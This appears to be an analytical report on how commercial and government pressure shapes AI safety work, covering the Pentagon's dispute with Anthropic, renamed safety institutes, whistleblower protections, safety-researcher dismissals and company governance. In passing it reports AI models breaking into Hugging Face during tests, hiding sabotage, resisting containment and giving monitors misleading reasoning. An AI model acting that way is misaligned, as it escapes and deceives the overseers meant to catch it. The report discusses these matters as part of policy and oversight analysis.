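OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the ban. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces a clause allowing the department to use the company's models "for all lawful purposes". The company said it shared Anthropic's two limits and had added a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. It also said it had told the government that Anthropic did not deserve the designation, and had asked it to offer the same contract terms to every AI company.

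Anthropic and OpenAI protect their limits differently. Anthropic's terms banned the two uses outright. OpenAI's contract bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so the clause has little force if none of them requires it. OpenAI says the contract applies the relevant laws and policies as they stood when it signed. The published wording gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on testing such weapons, but not for the rule on human control.

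OpenAI has technical protections that Anthropic lacked, so it can check for forbidden uses, whereas Anthropic had to trust its customer. OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud, runs its own filters, and has security-cleared staff involved in the work. On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added language to their agreement against intentional domestic surveillance, including surveillance that uses commercially purchased data. Critics cited by Axios thought the agreement still left broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens.

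Other companies followed. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, reported Pentagon agreements with seven companies on 1 May for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. Reuters' *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies* cites a report that Google's deal permits "any lawful government purpose".

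About 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved off Claude by September, according to Michael in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). He said the Pentagon had been wrong to depend on a single model, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic, and that is a sensible reason to buy from several suppliers. He also said military users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. He did not mention the suppliers' safety practices, although xAI had received an F in the Future of Life Institute's July index.

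### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in late March and that the administration appealed. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the designation made under the other law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court did not want to override the Pentagon's security judgements lightly during an active military conflict.

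In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had offered almost no evidence of a security risk. The Pentagon first claimed that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, then dropped that claim and argued that the company might sabotage a future version. The Pentagon also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

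On 25 September the appeals court upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the reasoning of the majority and the dissent.

| Question | Judge Lin, San Francisco | Appeals court majority, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Which law applied? | A 2010 defence procurement provision | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
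| What counts as a risk? | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To retaliate for Anthropic's speech | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic deserve a hearing first? | Yes | No, because the Pentagon needed to move quickly |
| What happened to the designation? | Lin struck it down | The court left it in place |

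The different definitions partly explain the conflict, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But the courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Hegseth mixed both motives in his announcement, attacking Anthropic's "arrogance" and "Silicon Valley ideology" while repeating his demand for unrestricted lawful use.

Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the appeals court's majority took seriously the danger that a heavily restricted model might stop working in the middle of a military operation. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* puts the argument in democratic terms, saying that a company may decline military work but may not embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Judge Karen Henderson dissented,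 saying that Congress had not written the law to cover a supplier that openly enforced terms the government disliked.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (Reuters, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

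### Limits on use and choices of research

The dispute shows that a government can make a safety limit very expensive. The original agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.1% of Anthropic's run-rate revenue in October 2026. The ban on dealing with military contractors threatened far more revenue. Anthropic told Lin's court that if the measures returned, it would lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and its total 2026 revenue would fall by several billion dollars. The government did not rebut those estimates.

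Even under Lin's ruling, a company can lose a customer over its safety limits. She wrote that the Pentagon remained free to choose its suppliers, but she objected to the wider punishment. Henderson warned that, under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. Employees of rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

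The court records contain much less about research. The Pentagon wanted different contract terms for an existing model, and Lin describes no demand that Anthropic cancel a safety project or start another. Anthropic's testing had led it to think Claude was not ready for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon rejected the limit Anthropic set as a result. That is closer to overruling a safety finding than to cutting research. Showing that military customers steer research would require records of what safety teams worked on before and after their company signed a military contract.

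One part of the appeals court's reasoning comes close to addressing alignment research. Anthropic argued that it could not interfere with a model already running on military systems. The court replied that the Pentagon would need new versions, whose behavior Anthropic influences through training. On this reading, training a model to refuse certain lawful requests could count as manipulation. A developer that wanted military contracts would then have a reason to avoid such training, even if its researchers thought it made the model safer.

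A government can complain about a model's refusals without objecting to safety. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Teaching a model to distinguish a public health agency from someone planning an attack is useful safety research, and a government customer may be the first to need it.

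Anthropic's new safety policy, which dropped its pause commitment, took effect on 24 February, the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum. The timing is weak evidence that the policy change was linked to the dispute. The change concerned when Anthropic would stop developing models, which was not among Hegseth's demands, and Anthropic refused those demands two days later.

### The renamed safety institutes

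Governments also employ safety researchers. Britain announced £100 million in early 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, and the United States launched its own institute that November. In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the US government renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The British change reduced the institute's scope, although Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, acknowledges that one might see it as largely branding. In 2023 the institute promised to study bias and misinformation, but it later said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". This affects research on discrimination more than research on catastrophic risks.

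The British institute has continued its safety testing of frontier models under its new name, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. But a few tests are not enough to tell whether the rest of its research has kept the same priorities.

The American institute's mission changed more. Its new duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". That could conflict with its testing, because if it found a serious flaw in an American model, publishing the result would help a foreign regulator argue for stricter rules. An institute can manage this conflict by letting its scientists publish without political approval, but the new mission gives officials a motive to interfere.

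Neither name shows whether public safety research shrank. The £100 million predates the renaming, so it cannot show what happened afterwards. A comparison would need each institute's annual spending, staff numbers and projects, with work on bias, weapons and loss of control counted separately.

### From "risks" to "prosperity"

Kraus also studied how the G7, a group of seven large democracies, has written about AI. In its 2023 code of conduct, the G7 asked developers to test for biological threats and for models that could copy themselves. In its 2024 documents, it discussed both risks and benefits. The leaders' June 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety" and focused mainly on the strain on power grids and the danger of missing out on the technology.

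Other bodies changed their tone too. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety". In its 2025 plan for adopting new technologies, NATO accepted "some acquisition and procedural risks" in order to move quickly. However, the G7 had also focused on benefits before 2023, so the cautious years after ChatGPT's release may have been the exception.

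A joint statement does not itself fund research, and Kraus lists plenty of safety work that continued, including joint testing by several national institutes and an international scientific report on AI safety. Specific instructions matter more than such statements. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan recommended removing misinformation, diversity and climate change from the Commerce Department's guide to managing AI risks. Like the British decision on bias, this discouraged work on social harms. Kraus thinks the Trump administration may extend its suspicion to all talk of AI risk, because some Republicans see "safety" as a cover for left-wing policy.

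France also shifted away from regulating AI, a year before Trump's re-election. In 2022 it proposed that the European Union's AI Act cover general-purpose models, but in late 2023 it opposed such rules. In between, the French developer Mistral had raised €105 million. One of Mistral's co-founders, the former digital minister Cédric O, warned that the Act could kill the company. In this case commercial pressure influenced a government, which then argued for weaker rules for the whole industry.

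### The government case for speed

Officials who favour speed argue that falling behind China would itself be a safety risk. American rules do not bind Chinese developers. If China built the most capable systems first, the United States might face cyberattacks or weapons it could not counter, and would have little say over how anyone used the technology. Trump expressed the idea in a post quoted by Mills: "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" In late 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build such systems first.

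The argument is strongest against rules that slow one country and leave its rival alone. But in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, rivals take more risks when they fear each other's victory, so fear of China makes the race more dangerous even when the fear is justified. A country that is a year ahead could test for several more months and stay ahead, but it won't if its government treats every delay as helping China.

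Governments can also compete with China without abandoning safety work. The Biden administration tightened controls on chip exports to China while promoting international safety commitments, and it reached an agreement with Xi Jinping on limiting AI's role in nuclear decisions. The Pentagon didn't always put capability first either. It gave up a model that Hegseth had praised because it wanted control over the model's military use.

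A second argument is that liability already disciplines companies. Mills reports that Trump and others told critics to remember the civil and criminal penalties for selling unsafe products. Courts can respond to actual harm, while a regulator has to guess which future dangers are serious. But liability deters poorly when the possible damage exceeds everything a company owns. Governments that chose lighter regulation have not always strengthened liability, either. The European Commission, for example, withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in the first half of 2025.

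Opponents of early rules also say that such rules favour incumbents. A rule that cost every developer €5 million a year would have used up nearly 5% of the €105 million Mistral raised in June 2023, but it would take about 0.01% of OpenAI's annual revenue today. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by exempting small companies. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Axios that the AI companies had stalled broad regulation for years, which would be odd if they expected to benefit from it.

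### Pressure in the other direction

Political pressure for caution grew during 2026. Early in the year, Tegmark saw signs of it in what he called a "Bernie to Bannon" coalition of left and right, alarmed by chatbots' effects on children. He expected the first laws to require tests for whether a model encourages self-harm, and hoped they would break the taboo against regulating AI. AP-NORC's October poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), found that 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

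The White House responded more to worries about AI than to calls to slow it down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its September agreement with the leading companies as an instruction to press ahead and police themselves. On the same day, Trump promised not to "stifle" the technology and ordered federal agencies to call it "Super Intelligence" instead of AI.

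Britain changed its position more clearly. In February 2025 it joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's statement, which discussed AI ethics. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He plans to seek an agreement on human oversight and independent checks when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. Such checks would create demand for research on monitoring and controlling advanced models, but governments have not yet agreed to them.

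## Can safety staff object, publish and be heard?

Companies rarely announce that they have overruled a safety finding, so outsiders usually learn of it from staff. In October 2026, twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives repeated one such account from *The New York Times*. According to the account, two employees warned OpenAI executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. Constantin (2026) adds in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Congress. If the account is accurate, it is clearer evidence of commercial pressure than the GPT-4o episode, because the executives gave the schedule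 as their reason.

Staff who know of such cases may have signed agreements not to discuss them. They may also own shares in the company or hope to work in the industry again. Those who do speak choose what to reveal, and they can rarely publish documents to support it.

### OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements

Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, risking nearly $2 million, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. After press coverage, OpenAI told former employees that they would keep their equity and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. The silence of people who left before then is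 therefore poor evidence that they had nothing to report.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that whistleblower laws protected reports of illegal conduct, but many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They wanted to warn managers and the public without retaliation, according to The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024). The letter described no particular incident. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* was sympathetic to people who warn early, but described the harms from language models so far as "funnier than they have been terrifying".

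Former OpenAI employees still have confidentiality obligations, even though the non-disparagement agreements have ended. They can now call the company reckless, but may be unable to describe the test result that led them to that opinion.

### Permission to publish

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research, based on interviews with seven of its current and former scientists. The company had introduced a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI. Some of the scientists said the company was most reluctant to release work that could help competitors or that made its Gemini models look worse than others. Google DeepMind said it remained committed to research and that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

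Delaying a paper on a better training method does little harm to safety research, and may even slow rivals down. But holding back unflattering comparisons would affect safety research directly, because much of it consists of looking for flaws.

Several people who left OpenAI have described similar limits. Fortune reported that Miles Brundage, who had led a team preparing for AGI, resigned in October 2024 and said the company had increasingly restricted what he could publish. Kokotajlo told Fortune that communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over which research was considered fit to publish, and that this had a "chilling effect" on work about the risks of AGI. More recently, the economic researcher Tom Cunningham told colleagues as he left that his team was becoming an advocacy arm for the company, according to a WIRED report summarised by Windows Central. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's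 chief strategy officer, rejected the criticism in an internal memo, arguing that OpenAI had to act on problems as well as study them.

Cunningham studied economics, so his complaint is more about unwelcome findings in general than about safety research. OpenAI has also published damaging results, including its 2026 finding that Astra could sometimes hide acts of sabotage. No frontier developer publishes a list of the papers it rejected, with the reasons. Such a list would show whether reviewers mainly protected secrets or reputations.

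### Resignations

Mrinank Sharma, who led a research team on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and posted his resignation letter publicly. He wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI, biological weapons and a series of connected crises. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, in himself and at Anthropic, where he said staff faced pressure to set aside what mattered most.

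Sharma did not say what the pressure was, who applied it or which decisions it had changed. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment two weeks later, but he had not mentioned that policy. His letter is evidence that a senior safety researcher felt a conflict between the company's values and its conduct, but it doesn't show that Anthropic overruled a finding or cut a project. Jan Leike's 2024 complaint about compute was far more specific, and reporters could check it with his colleagues.

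Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, reached many more people when he resigned from Anthropic that September. His resignation letter drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), and helped unite three senators with very different views on AI behind one bill. He said that people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reported that a senior colleague publicly agreed. Amodei called for slower development within days of the resignation (PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026)), though he may have been planning to do so anyway.

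Staff who stay can sometimes be equally blunt. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, wrote in September that there was a real chance of AI destroying humanity within a decade, and The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026) still listed him in that role in late November. Anthropic evidently tolerates alarming statements about AI in general. These are easier to tolerate than an employee revealing a particular failure, because they apply equally to its rivals and agree with what its own chief executive says.

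### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. Its investigation reportedly began with a September press article about the design of the Astra model. The design was said to improve performance but make the model's reasoning less visible. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), a summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting, says the security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and show their messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The team found chats with Ryan Greenblatt, some of them set to disappear. Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems.

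OpenAI said the three fired safety researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and committed a "significant breach of trust". A spokesperson described a pattern of misconduct that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo, a research leader praised the researchers' work and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI did not specify the information or the policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

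The researchers published their reply on 8 October. They denied leaking to the press and said they had dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. Each also gave a separate account:

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He said the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.
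- Balesni worked with other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to Kelvin Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.
- Wang said OpenAI told her the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her access for recruiting, that the IT department had not removed it when she asked, and that she reported opening a sensitive message by mistake within minutes.

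Both sides could be partly right. OpenAI had good reason to worry about secrets, especially after the recent arrest of an engineer accused of bugging its executives' meetings. Disappearing messages make it hard to establish what the researchers shared, which weakens both their defence and the company's case. All three researchers had publicly raised safety concerns or called for slower development in September, but Altman had endorsed slower development too, so their posts are weak evidence of a motive. On 22 October METR published a review that found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents, which shows that outsiders could still examine and publicly criticise the company.

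Whatever OpenAI's motive, if staff cannot tell which conversation with an evaluator got Korbak fired, their safest course is to have fewer such conversations. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared and why it justified dismissal. They also asked it to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information.

OpenAI has had similar disputes before. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaks (The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with outside researchers. He also said OpenAI had told him that it fired him rather than warning him because he had sent board members a memo about its weak security. *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, written by a critic, reports seeing no denial of that claim.

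In January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed sexual content in ChatGPT. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* reports that the company accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. In each case OpenAI gave a reason other than the employee's safety concerns. The public record doesn't establish retaliation in any of them, but they could still discourage other employees from objecting.

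### Doubts about unreleased models

Mills reported in *AI employees sound alarm* (24 November 2026) that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. The article relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the internal debates, some outside the companies. They said the models were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in tests, and that some hid their reasoning or gave monitors a misleading version of it. Some sources thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees said they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

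OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic agreed that the hardest safety work was still ahead, pointed to its recent delay in pretraining, and said it might hold back "even when it costs us". An Anthropic spokesperson added that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

A few disgruntled people are unlikely to have invented the concern, given so many sources at two rival companies. But the article doesn't give the number of employees who disagreed, and calling a model too powerful to sell also promotes it as advanced. The fear about profits is a prediction, since the models were still unreleased as of the report and executives had therefore not yet overruled their staff on releasing them.

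### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing safety staff for certain disclosures or using contracts to prevent those disclosures. The text reproduced by Counsel Stack covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" through catastrophic risk. The second ground includes dangers that are not illegal, which addresses one complaint in the 2024 open letter.

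The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in one of several listed ways, such as an AI model helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision (Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*). Beiermeister's worries about sexual content would probably not qualify.

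SB 53's protection for reporting catastrophic risk covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Coxon worked on pretraining, so it might not have covered him. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's older protection for reporting violations of law still covers other employees. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill. Winshell (2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed eligibility in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

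SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must give monthly updates to the person who reported a danger and inform its officers and directors at least quarterly, except those accused in the report (Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*). This makes it harder for a manager to suppress a warning but doesn't require anyone to act on it. The two employees who reportedly warned OpenAI about monitoring had already reached executives.

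In August 2026, no federal law specifically protected AI whistleblowers. That month, Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to strengthen the proposals before it. The best-known proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025.

| Protection | Who is covered | Protected disclosures | The October dismissals |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, rule against retaliation | Safety staff at frontier developers | Catastrophic danger or breaches of SB 53, reported to authorities or inside the company | Would not cover messages to METR or Greenblatt, but might cover warnings to managers |
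| California's older whistleblower law | Employees in any job | Violations of law, reported to authorities or inside the company | Would apply only if the researchers had reported a violation in one of these ways |
| SB 53, internal channel | Safety staff at large frontier developers | Anonymous reports in good faith of the same dangers and breaches | Would help only with reports made through the channel |
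| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as introduced | Employees and contractors | Legal violations, security weaknesses and public dangers, reported to federal officials, Congress or managers | Not in force, and would not cover messages to private groups |

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, reached much the same conclusion in remarks quoted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). He knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety organisations and thought there probably shouldn't be one. A company could hardly keep secrets if every employee could choose which outside groups to tell. But officials may lack the expertise to judge a technical warning, and people with that expertise often work at private safety organisations. Lawmakers could allow disclosures to a short list of approved evaluators who are legally bound to keep trade secrets.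 That would protect a researcher in Korbak's position without protecting leaks to the press or rivals.

### Who leaves and who stays

People who resign in protest are not a representative sample of their colleagues. Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers, and 30 of them believe executives ignore serious findings. If ten of those 30 leave in a year, along with five of the other 70, two-thirds of those leaving hold this view, compared with 30% of the original team. Reporters who interviewed only former employees would overestimate the discontent. But a survey of the 85 who remained would find that only 24% held this view, and the company could present that as an improvement.

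Money and fear can bias what current and former employees say about a company, either for or against it. Employees with valuable shares have a reason to think well of their company, while former employees may want to justify leaving or may now work for its critics. Coxon kept no shares in Anthropic and said he had not seen it compromise safety. His statement deserves some weight because it did not help his argument, although he was there too briefly to see much.

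An outside body could reduce these distortions by anonymously surveying all safety staff at each developer every year, including those who had recently left. It should focus on events more than feelings, asking staff whether managers had overruled a finding, blocked a paper or shortened a test in the past year, and what reason they gave. Ten reports of the same shortened test would be much stronger evidence than ten people saying they were worried.

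## What company structures can protect

Within a company, only the board can overrule executives who put the schedule ahead of a safety warning, and at most companies shareholders elect the board. OpenAI and Anthropic have each given a separate body power over the board to make it easier for directors to choose safety over revenue.

The best-known test of such a board came on 17 November 2023, when the nonprofit board that then controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, recalls that Altman returned four days later after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him left. The episode showed that directors with full legal authority can lose if employees and investors refuse to accept their decision. It did not test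 whether a board could stop a dangerous model, because an independent review blamed the dismissal on a breakdown in trust.

### What a public benefit corporation must do

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, and so is OpenAI's main business. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's public benefit as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

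The law doesn't fix how much weight each interest gets. Suppose another month of testing would cost $2 billion in sales. The directors could approve the delay with little risk of losing a lawsuit over the lost profit. They could also reject it, provided they made an informed decision and had no personal conflict of interest. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. The company must report to them on its public benefit at least every two years, but the law doesn't require an outside audit.

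Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to illustrate how a public benefit corporation differs from an ordinary company. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern. The status therefore protects directors who choose to put safety first, but it does little to encourage that choice.

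### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic explained in 2023 that public benefit status lets directors consider the public's interests but doesn't make them answerable to the public. It created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to give directors an incentive to consider those interests. The Trust has five seats for people with no financial stake in the company, and it elects some of the directors.

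Anthropic's board picked the Trust's first trustees. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), existing trustees now choose new ones by majority vote after notifying a board committee. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable indefinitely. These rules stop investors from filling the Trust with their allies, but they leave the trustees answerable mainly to one another.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists four trustees and one empty seat. They are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The original five included the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. None of the current four comes from alignment research, which fits Mowshowitz's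 view that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees would need advice from Anthropic's staff or outside reviewers to judge a disputed technical finding.

The Trust can elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, although one needs additional approval. Its appointees first became a majority in April 2026, when the Trust chose Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. In May another of its directors resigned, and the seat was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the forum writer loops (2026). That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. Because Amodei, as chief executive, can break ties, he and the other shareholder-elected directors could have outvoted the Trust's appointees for more than four months.

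Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the Trust a second set of powers, mostly over Risk Reports, the company's regular assessments of the danger its models pose.

| Decision | The Trust's role | Who else decides |
|---|---|---|
| Electing the board | Elects and can remove four of seven directors | The founders' special share normally settles the other three seats |
| An ordinary Risk Report | Receives it after approval | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy |
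| A Risk Report in which marginal risk plays a major role | Must approve it | The board must also approve it |
| Outside review of a Risk Report | Can require one, and must approve the reviewers | Anthropic selects the reviewers |
| A change to the policy | Gives advice | The board |

The Trust can therefore withhold approval when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are already dangerous. But Anthropic's executives draft the reports, so they are the first to judge how much that argument matters. The reports also don't accompany each release, so customers may already be using a model when the trustees read about it. Because the Trust only advises on policy changes, the board could remove the Trust's approval power even if the trustees objected. The trustees' main recourse would be to replace directors.

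Anthropic wrote in 2023 that shareholders could also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agreed, and that the required majorities would rise as the Trust gained power. A critic at AI Lab Watch objected that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked. In October 2026, loops found no shareholder override in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

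Mowshowitz concluded from the share prospectus that the founders could overrule the Trust if they had the employees' support. Employees other than the founders receive a special class of share that votes on a few matters. That makes the Trust vulnerable in a situation like OpenAI's in 2023, when the staff sided with the chief executive against the board. The Trust has appointed directors, but there is no publicly known case of it removing one or rejecting a Risk Report.

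### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit parent became the OpenAI Foundation and its business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The foundation received about 26% of the shares, but its control comes from a separate right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, negotiated conditions before letting the restructuring proceed:

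- On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair stays off the corporation's board but can attend its meetings and see its papers.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the corporation's board.
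- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

The first condition is stricter than ordinary public benefit law because it doesn't let directors weigh profit. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. However, a director who believed that a careless rival would otherwise build AGI first could argue that a quick release served that mission. Directors would also have to agree that a decision was about safety for the condition to apply.

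The committee has more direct power than Anthropic's Trust because it can stop a particular launch without replacing anyone. Its weakness is that it is too close to the company. When the restructuring took effect, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the corporation's board. Two directors who were not on that board could raise an objection but not outvote the rest. The committee also depends on the company to tell it about problems.

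The committee is not publicly known to have stopped a release. OpenAI's account of how it approved Astra doesn't show what the committee did. A veto over releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an internal test. To prevent it, the committee would have had to demand better testing safeguards beforehand.

Public officials outside the company can enforce OpenAI's conditions, which is an advantage over the Trust, but they can also agree to relax them. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify the agreement because its structure was hurting its valuation before a stock market listing. The same article discusses a Harvard paper that favored Anthropic's model but noted that a supermajority of investors could end the Trust.

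### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Meta develops AI alongside its advertising business, and xAI is part of SpaceX. None of them has a separate body with a legal right to put safety ahead of profit. DeepMind spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Owners who control enough votes can adopt or drop public benefit corporation status. xAI began with that status in Nevada and had dropped it by May 2024, according to CNBC.

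Directors of ordinary companies can still pay for safety research, because they can argue that an accident would hurt shareholders in the long run. They would have more trouble defending a sacrifice they expected never to pay off.

Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes, so he could spend heavily on safety against other shareholders' wishes. Meta still got a low grade in the Future of Life Institute's safety index, while Google DeepMind scored only slightly below OpenAI without a comparable structure. These grades suggest that leaders' priorities matter at least as much as legal structure, though three companies are too few to isolate the effect of structure.

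### What a stock market listing changes

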